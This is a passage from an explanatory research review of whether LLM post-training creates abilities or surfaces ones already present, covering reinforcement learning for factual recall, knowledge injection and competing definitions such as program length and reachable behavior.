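| Event included in the prompt | 49 | 86 | 34 | 71 |

In the third row, the models were trained on the direct questions, so the scores of 65 and 81 show only how well they memorized the answers. The multihop scores test whether the models can use the facts.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model absorb new knowledge, but the multihop scores only weakly support this. The reasoning-trained model already led the base model by 15 points before either had learned about the events. Fine-tuning on the facts added 28 points to its score and 25 to the base model's, a difference of three questions. Reasoning training clearly made the model better at multihop questions, but this experiment can't show that it also made new facts easier to learn.

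In the last row, the base model answered only 34 percent of the multihop questions even with the event in the prompt, which suggests that its main problem was combining facts. The reasoning-trained model did much better with the event in the prompt than after fine-tuning on it, scoring 71 compared with 55.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, argues that post-training is also too late to teach the basic skills of using knowledge. Part of the evidence comes from tests of base models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. In one test, the model is given three people's birth years and told that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. It must then give the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years would score 33 percent, and most models did little better. The best models scored about 50 percent,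 including an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60.6 on MMLU.

Allen-Zhu did not post-train any of these models. The claim that later training can't easily fix the problem comes from earlier experiments in the series. In one experiment, models that could recall facts had trouble comparing or classifying them unless they wrote the facts down first. Teaching them to do this without that step would have required something closer to continued pretraining than a short post-training stage.

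The results on Facts100, Raghavendra and colleagues' set of events, are compatible with this argument if the skill in question is reasoning without written steps. Their reasoning training taught the model to state the relevant event before working through the question, which more than doubled its multihop score when the event was in the prompt. The Llama base model may also have started with more of the skill, since Meta trained the closely related Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 times as many tokens as most of Allen-Zhu's models. Post-training can evidently teach a model to use facts when it reasons in writing, at least when the base model is strong enough.

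### When training does add knowledge

Training adds knowledge more reliably when developers present each fact in many ways. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of teaching facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. One repeats the same statement, while the other uses restatements, questions and implications of the fact. On questions that required using the facts, models trained on repeated statements scored 26 to 28 points lower under strict grading than under lenient grading. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

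Synthetic continued pretraining applies the same idea to whole documents. Continued pretraining trains an existing model on more text, still by predicting each next token. It works poorly when the source is small, because each fact appears only a few times. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes EntiGraph, a method that expands a small collection of documents into a much larger and more varied synthetic one before training. The original collection was 10,000 times smaller than the smallest that recent projects had used to adapt a model to a new field. Yang reports that the expanded text lets a model learn effectively from the small collection.

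A model learns much less from a few plain statements. In the Facts100 experiment, the base model's multihop score rose only from 12 to 16 after three passes through descriptions of the events.

Midtraining can also raise knowledge scores, since it uses far more text than most post-training and developers can choose that text for its content. In Olmo 3's main midtraining stage, which was meant to teach both knowledge and math, scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests rose, but math scores rose far more. The same imbalance therefore appears before post-training begins.

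## How reinforcement learning improves recall of stored facts

A model can fail to answer a factual question even though the fact is stored in its weights. Training can therefore raise the model's recall score without adding new facts, by making the stored ones easier to produce.

### Stored facts and accessible facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave each model about 100 words of the article, ending just before the fact, and prompted it either to continue the text or to answer a question about the next detail. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's responses to either prompt were correct.

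The recall test had four short questions for each fact, which the model answered with the article removed. It had to get each question right more than half the time. For example, one fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Two of the questions ask for the club, and the other two ask for the band.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. The definitions exaggerate this gap, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one prompt but as recalled only if it succeeds on four. But on the direct questions alone, GPT-5 failed on about 17 percent of the facts it had stored. Smaller models had stored fewer of the facts. Gemma 3 was missing 23 percent of them at 27 billion parameters and 85 percent at 1 billion.

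Models recall stored facts more easily when they are given answer options. GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of its stored facts when asked directly and 74 percent when asked in reverse, but reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, could therefore give different results from a recall test that covered the same facts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions. Its score on TriviaQA, which they asked without answer options, fell from 65.0 to 44.0, while its score on the non-medical subjects in MMLU rose from 64.8 to 65.5. They examined 300 trivia questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after. For 77 percent of them, the new answer was too long or in the wrong form. With four worked examples in the prompt,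 the model answered 90 percent of the 300 correctly again, so it had kept nearly all of these facts but had stopped giving them as short answers.

### Rewarding correct answers

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can directly improve recall in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The prompt asked for a short answer, such as a name, with no reasoning. Each model gave five answers to each training question, and a larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, compared each one with the reference answer and gave it a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers trained the models with GRPO, the algorithm from the math experiments, going through the questions eight times.

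A model could do well on the test by memorizing if the test questions covered the same facts as the training questions. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues searched for similar pairs of training and test questions, used a language model to judge which pairs asked for the same fact, and removed the test questions in those pairs. They removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

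The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the reference answers. Preference tuning pairs each reference answer with the model's most common wrong answer. In rejection fine-tuning, the model answers each question several times and then trains on one of its own correct answers. This method trains only on correct answers, while reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

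| Test | Before | SFT | DPO | Rejection fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 36.7 | 46.4 |
| TriviaQA | 63.5 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 65.2 | 69.9 |
| PopQA | 23.5 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Reinforcement learning removed 23 percent of Llama's errors on Natural Questions, 17 percent on TriviaQA and 10 percent on PopQA. For comparison, replacing the Tülu 2 mixture with the Tülu 3 mixture removed 20 percent of the 8B model's errors on MATH. The other two models gained 13 to 14 points on Natural Questions, about 11 on TriviaQA and 5 to 6 on PopQA. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also gained 15 points on Natural Questions, so the effect isn't limited to small models.

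PopQA gives the weakest evidence that reinforcement learning is needed. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced 6.0 points of Llama's 7.9-point gain on this test and 5.1 points of Qwen's 5.3-point gain. PopQA's questions come from templates, and Yang and colleagues split them randomly into training and test sets, so both sets follow the same patterns. Fine-tuning on the reference answers can teach a model what kind of answer fits each template. Natural Questions doesn't use templates, and supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered Llama's score on it.

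On SimpleQA, no method changed any model's score by as much as 1 point. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' low starting scores of 4 to 5 percent, which left too few correct answers to reward. Models of this size may also never have stored most of these facts, since the test's developers selected questions that larger models had trouble with.

### How rare answers become likely ones

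Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 5 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time. Its most probable answer is wrong, so a vote among many samples would also give a wrong answer. But 32 samples would include the right answer at least once about 81 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning can raise the score on such a question by making the right answer more probable than the wrong one.

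The sampling results fit this account. After reinforcement learning, the models did as well with one or two samples per question as the original models did with 16 or 32. With 256 samples per question, the gap was much smaller, so the original models could already produce most of the newly recalled answers occasionally. Choosing the most common of 32 answers from the original models barely improved their scores.

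Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each test question from the original models and looked at the questions where the most probable answer was wrong. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning corrected the answers to about 52 percent of those questions when 9 to 16 of the samples had been right. When none of the samples had been right, it corrected 6 to 13 percent.

They then sorted the training questions in the same way and trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from different groups. Questions that the original model had never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18 percent of the training data. Training on these alone recovered about 83 percent of the gain from the full dataset. Training on questions with 3 to 64 correct samples recovered 70 percent, and training on those with 65 or more recovered 31 percent.

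These percentages add up to far more than 100, so they are not shares of the total gain. The models could learn many of the same things from different groups of questions. They probably learned least from easy questions because all five answers were often correct, which left no difference between answers for GRPO to learn from.

A model can learn from a question it got wrong in all 128 samples, because its chance of answering correctly may still be above zero. If a model gives the right answer 0.5 percent of the time, there is a 53 percent chance that all 128 samples will be wrong. Training then gives the model another 40 attempts at the question, five in each of eight passes, with an 18 percent chance of at least one success. Yang and colleagues saw the average reward on these questions start near zero and rise steadily, as training reinforced the rare successes.

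This is compatible with reinforcement learning helping the model recall facts it already stores. It also suggests why reinforcement learning avoids the harm that Gekhman and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned a model on facts it didn't know. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers the model produced itself, so it mostly strengthens existing associations.

The source of those rare successes is still somewhat uncertain. A model can guess the right answer by luck, and the reward then reinforces that answer, so reinforcement learning could teach a few new facts from the training questions. It could not teach the answers to the test questions this way, because the models never saw those questions in training. A correct answer to a test question after 128 failures suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model had already stored the fact and that it was very hard to recall.

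### Reasoning toward a stored fact

Written reasoning can also help with recall, though Yang and colleagues did not let their models use it. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but got at most 20 percent right when they had not stored the fact. The questions needed no deduction, so the extra text probably helped the models recall the facts.

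Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained this kind of reasoning by applying reinforcement learning to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. An exact match received the full reward, and a response that only contained the answer received half. The model could reason before answering, but the reward for a correct answer did not depend on how it reasoned. To score the results, they had another model extract one answer from each response, then checked whether that answer contained the reference answer.

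The TriviaQA score rose from 60.1 to 70.0. The gains were smaller on tests the model had not trained on. Natural Questions rose from 30.7 to 34.9, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, rose from 25.5 to 27.6. SimpleQA rose only from 3.5 to 4.1, a difference small enough to be noise. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct reasoning, without further rounds of sampling, raised the TriviaQA score only to 63.8.

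The reasoning did not clearly improve. It grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and in the cases Ma and Hewitt read that training had fixed, the right answer often just appeared sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model gave Rudyard Kipling immediately. This looks more like the change in answer probabilities that Yang and colleagues found than a better method of searching memory.

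A model's method of searching its stored facts is easier to see when the facts form a hierarchy. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models from the same families. In one of its tests, MedConceptsQA, models choose the meaning of a medical code from four options. DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1 percent when asked to answer directly, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8. When the prompt told both models to recall the code's place in the hierarchy before choosing, they scored 71.7 and 79.2, and the gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5.

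For code 57.95, DeepSeek-V3 at first chose a procedure that lowers pressure in the eye. With the structured prompt, it recalled that category 57 covers operations on the bladder and correctly chose replacement of a urinary catheter. The other options concerned the eye, a joint and the heart, so the category alone was enough to identify the answer. Part of the improvement on this test may therefore come from eliminating options rather than recalling what each code means.

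Zhang and colleagues also asked models for the nearest common ancestor of two patent codes, which can require recalling several levels of a hierarchy. They scored each model's reconstruction of the path from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.87 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.73 when the paths had two steps in total, but R1 led by 0.11 when they had six. There were only 20 questions at each length, and the two models differ in more than reinforcement learning. On PopQA, the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of a later model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had the same score when asked for a direct answer.

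### Answer style, grading and guessing

A recall score can also rise because a model learns to write answers in the form the grader expects. In Ma and Hewitt's results, the model's TriviaQA score rose by 27.1 points under exact-match scoring but by 9.9 under more tolerant scoring, so nearly two-thirds of the exact-match gain came from the form of the answers.

*Beyond Reasoning* uses a judge that accepts different wordings, which should reduce this problem. Rewarding only exact matches should teach answer style especially well, but when Yang and colleagues did this, Llama's score on Natural Questions rose by just 2 points. Style alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 16-point gain.

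The judge was not too lenient either. Yang and colleagues had people check 200 answers, half from before reinforcement learning and half from after. The judge had accepted none of the 80 answers that people marked wrong. All its mistakes were rejections of answers that people accepted, 11 of 56 before training and 5 of 64 after.

The judge therefore overstated the improvement in this sample. Correct answers rose from 45 to 59 percent by its count, but only from 56 to 64 percent by the human count. The trained models probably gave clearer answers, which made the judge less likely to reject correct ones. With only 100 answers from each stage, the 8-point gain in the human count is too uncertain to use as a correction, but the true improvement in recall may be noticeably smaller than reported.

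The judge's mistakes could also affect the result for questions with no correct answer in 128 samples. If the judge kept rejecting a correct answer because of its form, the model would seem unable to recall the fact even though it had given the right answer. Training on such questions would then teach the expected form. Human grading of the answers to these questions would show how common this is.

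Guessing is harder to rule out, because Yang and colleagues' reward gives the same zero to a wrong answer and a refusal, so the model loses nothing by guessing. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) instead gave refusals a smaller reward than correct answers, penalized wrong answers, and also rewarded accurate reasoning. This training made a 7-billion-parameter model more cautious without improving its recall. On 300 SimpleQA questions, its wrong answers fell from 78 to 58 percent and its refusals doubled to 41 percent, but the number of correct answers stayed at 5.

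When Yang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, accuracy rose for every pair that did not involve SimpleQA. This counts against the explanation that the model learns which answers are common for each type of question. SimpleQA can't separate this explanation from better recall, because its questions are hard both to guess and to recall.

Zhang and colleagues ran the best test of learned guessing. They trained Qwen3 8B on 731 PopQA questions that it had failed three times and whose answers seemed to be absent from its pretraining data. They couldn't search that data, so they searched an open collection of text and chose facts whose subject and answer never appeared near each other. The model had also failed the 208 test questions three times, but the subject and answer of each appeared together more than 100 times. The training questions asked for things like directors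 and authors, while the test questions asked for composers, parents and capitals, so learning the common answers to one type of question would help little on the test.

| Training method | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference answers | 1.0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, answers sampled once | 2.4% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, answers resampled for each batch | 9.6% |
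| Reinforcement learning, answers sampled once | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, answers resampled before each update | 10.1% |

The original model scored zero because Zhang and colleagues chose questions it had failed, so it would probably answer a few correctly on another try even without more training. Supervised fine-tuning had the same advantage and reached only 1.0 percent. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning improves access to stored facts in general, although its score of 10.1 percent is just 21 questions. One weakness is that the training reward accepted any response containing the right answer, which could teach a model to name several candidates.

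The table also shows that training on newly sampled answers mattered more than learning from incorrect ones. With frequent resampling, rejection fine-tuning did almost as well as reinforcement learning. It did much worse in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where Llama scored 36.7 on Natural Questions after rejection fine-tuning and 46.4 after reinforcement learning, possibly because they resampled only once per pass through the data. Zhang and colleagues' test was also too small to detect a difference of a few points. Both teams found that training on fixed reference answers was much less effective on these questions.

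### Why knowledge scores can stay flat anyway

Recall probably stays flat after ordinary post-training partly because that training seldom rewards it. Ma and Hewitt describe math and coding as the usual subjects of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and PopQA scores stayed level or fell during that stage in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. When Yang and colleagues rewarded correct factual answers instead, PopQA scores rose by 5 to 8 points in models of similar size. No one in these studies tested the explanation directly by adding factual questions to a full training mixture while keeping everything else the same.

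Even training that targets recall can't help a model produce facts it never stored. The lack of progress on SimpleQA suggests that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reach this limit early. Larger models have stored more facts and may have more to gain.

It is less clear whether such training would raise MMLU scores, because Yang and colleagues, Ma and Hewitt, and Zhang and colleagues did not test on MMLU. The gain would probably be smaller than on recall tests, since answer options already help a model retrieve facts that it can't produce unaided. Recall could therefore improve while the MMLU score stays flat, just as the TriviaQA score fell 21 points in Chen and colleagues' experiment while the MMLU score held steady.

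## Definitions that separate created abilities from surfaced ones

Rewarding correct answers to factual questions mostly surfaces facts that a model already stores, but skills are harder to classify. Training on thousands of worked math problems looks like teaching because there are so many problems, but it can look like surfacing if they contain little information. Researchers have used at least four definitions of an ability that was "already there", and they disagree about post-training partly because they use different definitions.

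### The number of examples

The superficial alignment hypothesis implies that if a score stops rising after a few training examples, the model already had the ability. Raghavendra and colleagues treat the idea that scores level off quickly as one of the hypothesis's central claims. They call the hypothesis an oversimplification, partly because math scores kept rising as they added examples.

The number of training examples is not a reliable way to tell whether training created an ability or surfaced one. A model may need many examples to become reliable at something it could nearly do before, such as finishing a long answer within a token limit. It can also learn a fact it could not have known, such as the result of last week's election, from a single sentence.

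The result also depends on model size. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 was enough to bring out substantial reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved little or got worse. By this test, only the largest model already had the ability, but the smaller models might have had it too and needed more training to use it.

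Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that accuracy can't cleanly separate the two cases. A model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from its training data that also helps on new examples:

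EDL = (sum of the losses on n training examples, each measured before the model trains on it) − n × (final loss on test examples)

The loss is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/32, the loss is 5 bits.

Suppose two models start at a loss of 5 bits per answer and both end at 1 bit after 1,000 examples. One stays at 5 bits for 20 examples and then drops to 1, so its EDL is 20 × 4 = 80 bits. The other improves steadily and averages 2 bits above its final loss, so its EDL is about 2,000 bits. The first model probably had most of the ability before training. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and reports that a few bits from a single example can sometimes be enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its maximum performance.

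### Lambert's elicitation view

Nathan Lambert, first author of *Tülu 3*, accepts that post-training can produce large gains but still credits pretraining with most of a model's potential. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post on the site Interconnects, he describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model. He compares this to Formula 1 racing, where teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then make the car much faster during the season by improving its aerodynamics. For example, new post-training raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

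Lambert thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong because post-training changes more than style. For example, reinforcement learning on some math problems can teach a base model to write out a full chain of thought, which raises its scores on many reasoning tests.

Lambert also takes the efficiency of reinforcement learning as evidence that the useful methods were already in the base model. One project used up to 14.3 million examples to improve a model's math through supervised fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can reach much higher scores. But the number of problems understates the amount of training, since the model attempts each problem many times.

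Lambert now expects the elicitation view to hold only for lighter post-training, not for the most compute-intensive frontier models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and that post-training has grown quickly since. But more computing power doesn't by itself show that training created an ability, because making a very rare success reliable can also take a lot of computation.

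The elicitation view is also hard to test, because small and large gains both fit it unless we can separately measure what the base model contained.

### The length of the shortest program

One such measure comes from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, in which Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues count the bits needed to get a given performance out of a model. A task T consists of a distribution of questions and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ on average:

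C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program can also use a model with weights θ, without counting the weights toward its length, the definition becomes:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, using θ) ≥ δ }

The amount of information a pretrained model contains about a task is the difference in length between the shortest program that performs the task without the model and the shortest one that uses it. A program that solved 90 percent of grade-school word problems without a language model would presumably have to be very long, because it would have to include everything needed to understand English. With a language model, the program might only need to load the model and show it a few sample problems. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

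Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the shortest one that reached each score. Some programs store a prompt and place it before every question. Others store training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. A third kind stores an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and attaches it to the model. Earlier work had treated good prompts, small datasets and small adapters as separate evidence for the hypothesis, and this method compares all three by program length.

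The programs use the model's predictions to compress the text they store. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 50 percent takes 1 bit. Examples that the model can mostly predict therefore add very little to a program's length.

Without adaptation, SmolLM3 and the 7B and 32B Olmo 3 models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits raised the 32B model's score to 72.2 percent. If that program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, the script took up 3,704 of those bits and the sample problems about 650. A program of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, reached 78.4 percent, and much longer programs did not do substantially better. On IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with programs of slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

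Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models. The pretrained SmolLM3's GSM8K score leveled off at 58.4 percent, and only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes). The post-trained version reached 82.8 percent, and programs longer than about 10⁴ bits (1.25 kilobytes) barely changed its score. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to access.

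The gigabyte figure probably greatly overstates the complexity. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, so 5 × 10¹⁰ bits is roughly the size of a complete copy of its weights. The compressed math dataset is only about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored this dataset and repeated the fine-tuning should produce the same weights while being less than a thousandth as long as that copy.

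Before post-training, the 7B Olmo 3 model needed far shorter programs than SmolLM3 to reach its best scores, 5 × 10⁶ bits for GSM8K and 2.5 × 10⁷ bits for IFEval. Post-training probably shortened the necessary programs by a factor of hundreds or thousands, rather than the factor of 5 million that the SmolLM3 figures suggest.

Even this smaller reduction may not all come from learning general skills in post-training. Both models' post-training data included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so the models were trained for these specific tests. The pretrained versions also came from before midtraining, so midtraining may account for some of the reduction. The experiments did not include a knowledge or coding test.

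A short program can also be very hard to find, just as a safe's combination is hard to guess. The measure counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. These parameters contain little information, but someone still has to find the right values. A short program therefore doesn't show that a user could have gotten the same performance from the base model with feasible effort.

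### Complete solutions and component skills

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu starts from two measurements of what the base model can do with a feasible number of attempts. "Full-solution support" is how readily repeated sampling produces a complete correct solution. "Primitive coverage" is how well the model carries out each component skill when the prompt names the next step and supplies the intermediate result. The weakest component determines the coverage score because a single unreliable step can ruin a solution.

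These measurements describe three situations. If a model can carry out the components and sometimes produces full solutions, reinforcement learning mainly makes those solutions more reliable, which Qu calls amplification. A "composition-limited" model has the components but almost never combines them correctly. An "acquisition-limited" model lacks some of the components, so it may need more examples before reinforcement learning can help. Amplification clearly surfaces an existing ability and teaching a missing component creates a new one, but learning to combine existing components is harder to classify.

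Qu's experiments with five-digit strings cover all three situations. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit. The table shows Qwen3 1.7B's scores, in percent, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Earlier supervised training | F alone | G alone | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100 | 0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 97 | 0 | 0.3 → 17.2 | 3.3 → 37.6 |
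| F and G | 100 | 100 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 100 | 100 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100.0 |

The last row fits amplification well, since pass@1 rises more than pass@64. The second row is more surprising because the model solved some problems that require G, even though it scored zero when asked to perform G alone. Its training had included G only as part of combinations, and the test of component skills did not detect a skill that the model could use in context.

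That model also improved with reinforcement learning, but the model that performed both operations perfectly and never produced a full solution did not. Qu acknowledges the experiments don't show that measuring component skills makes predictions more accurate than measuring full solutions alone.

Applying the framework to real math problems would be harder, because people can divide a solution into steps in many ways. Qu suggests giving the base model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If the model usually finishes from the third step but never succeeds from the beginning, its main difficulty is probably planning or combining steps.

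### What the model can reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask whether training makes reachable behavior more likely or brings new behavior within reach. They start from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the kind of objective that Tülu 3 used in its last stage. The distribution of responses that maximizes this objective is

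q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp[R(x, y) / β] / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, R is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Z rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1. Li and Liu call this a free-energy account because the objective has the same form as free energy in physics, with low energy corresponding to high reward. Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula if we assign low energy to responses that are more common in the training examples than in the base model's output.

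Reweighting alone can raise scores sharply. Suppose the base model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, a correct solution earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. The formula then multiplies the odds of a correct solution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises the success rate to 99.6 percent. If the base model had succeeded only once in a million attempts, the same reward would raise the rate to about 2 percent.

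Li and Liu sort model behaviors into four cases. Some are already common, and training makes them more stable. Others are rare but appear with enough sampling. Some lie behind "barriers", meaning the model must first get through a series of unlikely steps, as in a long task that uses tools. Getting past a barrier may take search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that supply information. The rest are out of reach without new information or a different way of learning. The first two cases count as surfacing an ability, and bringing the last two within reach counts as creating one.

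In this account, the training method doesn't determine whether an ability is created or surfaced. Reinforcement learning may only reweight responses the model could already produce, while supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may let it produce new ones. In the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues, distillation raised scores at every number of attempts tested, which fits this view.

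The formula doesn't determine where the boundary lies. A language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so no response is strictly out of reach. The formula also describes the best possible outcome of training, while in practice a model learns only from the responses it samples. If a solution requires ten steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time, it will produce the full solution about once in a million attempts. Whether this is a rare behavior or one behind a barrier depends on how many attempts we consider feasible. Li and Liu offer no standard way to set this boundary, and they ran no experiments.

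Many kinds of instruction following may be behaviors that base models already produce easily. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide indirect support in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*. They gave base models pairs of responses of similar length, in which one response met every criterion and the other broke at least one, and checked which response each model ranked higher. On AdvancedIF, a test of complex instructions, base models' accuracy at this correlated at 0.91 with the scores of their post-trained versions.

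Base models therefore already differ in how well they recognize a response that follows instructions. This is weaker evidence that they could produce one. Better models might also do well on both measures for unrelated reasons.

### Where the definitions disagree

The next table applies the four definitions to each kind of ability. "Measured" means experiments have tested something close to the definition, and "inferred" means the answer is a judgment from related evidence. Factual knowledge has two rows because recalling a stored fact is very different from learning a new one.

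| Ability | Number of examples | Program length | Solutions and components | Reachable behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Helpful style surfaced, exact constraints partly created (measured) | Surfaced (measured) | Simple constraints surfaced, hard combinations unclear (inferred) | Mostly surfaced (inferred) |
| Math | Depends on the base model (measured) | Surfaced for grade-school problems (measured) | Mostly surfaced by reinforcement learning (solutions measured, components inferred) | Mostly surfaced by reinforcement learning, partly created by distillation (measured) |
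| Coding | Short functions mostly surfaced, software repair created (measured) | Short functions surfaced (inferred) | Short programs mostly surfaced (solutions measured, components inferred) | Short programs mostly surfaced (measured), software repair partly created (inferred) |
| Recall of stored facts | Surfaced (inferred) | Surfaced (inferred) | Surfaced (measured) | Surfaced (measured) |
| New facts | Created (inferred) | Created (inferred) | Created (inferred) | Created (inferred) |

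If we use the number of training examples needed to judge whether math ability was created or surfaced, the result depends on the model. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B did nearly as well with 1,000 solutions as with 889,000, while Llama 3.2 3B needed the larger datasets.

Program length and the number of examples can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same training run. The math score of Llama 3 8B was still rising at 7,500 examples, which suggests that training was creating an ability. But the math data used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress to about 76 bits per example, and at that rate 7,500 examples would fit in about 71 kilobytes. Even if the GSM8K solutions took ten times as much space, the dataset would be under a megabyte, so by program length the run looks like it surfaced an existing ability.

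More experiments of the same kind would not settle this, because the two definitions measure different things. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the performance level δ in their definition partly for this reason. A short program may be enough to reach 78 percent on GSM8K, but reaching 95 percent may require much more information.

Distillation can also make the definitions disagree. Training on a teacher's solutions may let a model solve problems that it had failed in every feasible number of attempts, which counts as creating an ability under the definition based on attempts. Under the definition based on program length, the same solutions would add only a few bits to the program if the base model could already predict most of each solution from its first few steps.

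Whether post-training creates or surfaces coding ability depends on the task. When Yue and colleagues allowed many attempts, base models caught up with their trained versions on short programs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that longer reinforcement learning in *ProRL* expanded what models could solve on some difficult coding tasks but plateaued on others.

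Software repair requires many steps in sequence, so it may lie behind the kind of barrier Li and Liu describe. Song and colleagues greatly raised a model's success rate on software issues, but they did not report how many issues the original model could resolve given hundreds of attempts. That figure would help show how much of the ability was new.

All four definitions treat new facts as created, but the program-length definition does so only if we also consider what the program contains. Picking one answer from a million equally likely candidates takes about 20 bits. At that rate, the answers to all 14,000 PopQA questions would fit in about 35 kilobytes, less than a quarter of the length of the program that reached 78.4 percent on GSM8K. A model that had learned none of the answers could therefore get a perfect score with a short program containing them.

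The formal definition guards against this by comparing the task's complexity with and without the language model. An answer key would be fairly short even without the model, so the difference would show that the model contributed little. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not measure a task's complexity without a model, so they can't make this comparison in practice.

The rate at which the score rises with program length is more informative. In a domain of a million unrelated facts that the model doesn't know, raising the score by one percentage point takes about 200,000 bits (10,000 facts at 20 bits each). On GSM8K, a 4,358-bit program raised the 32B Olmo 3 model's score by more than 40 points.
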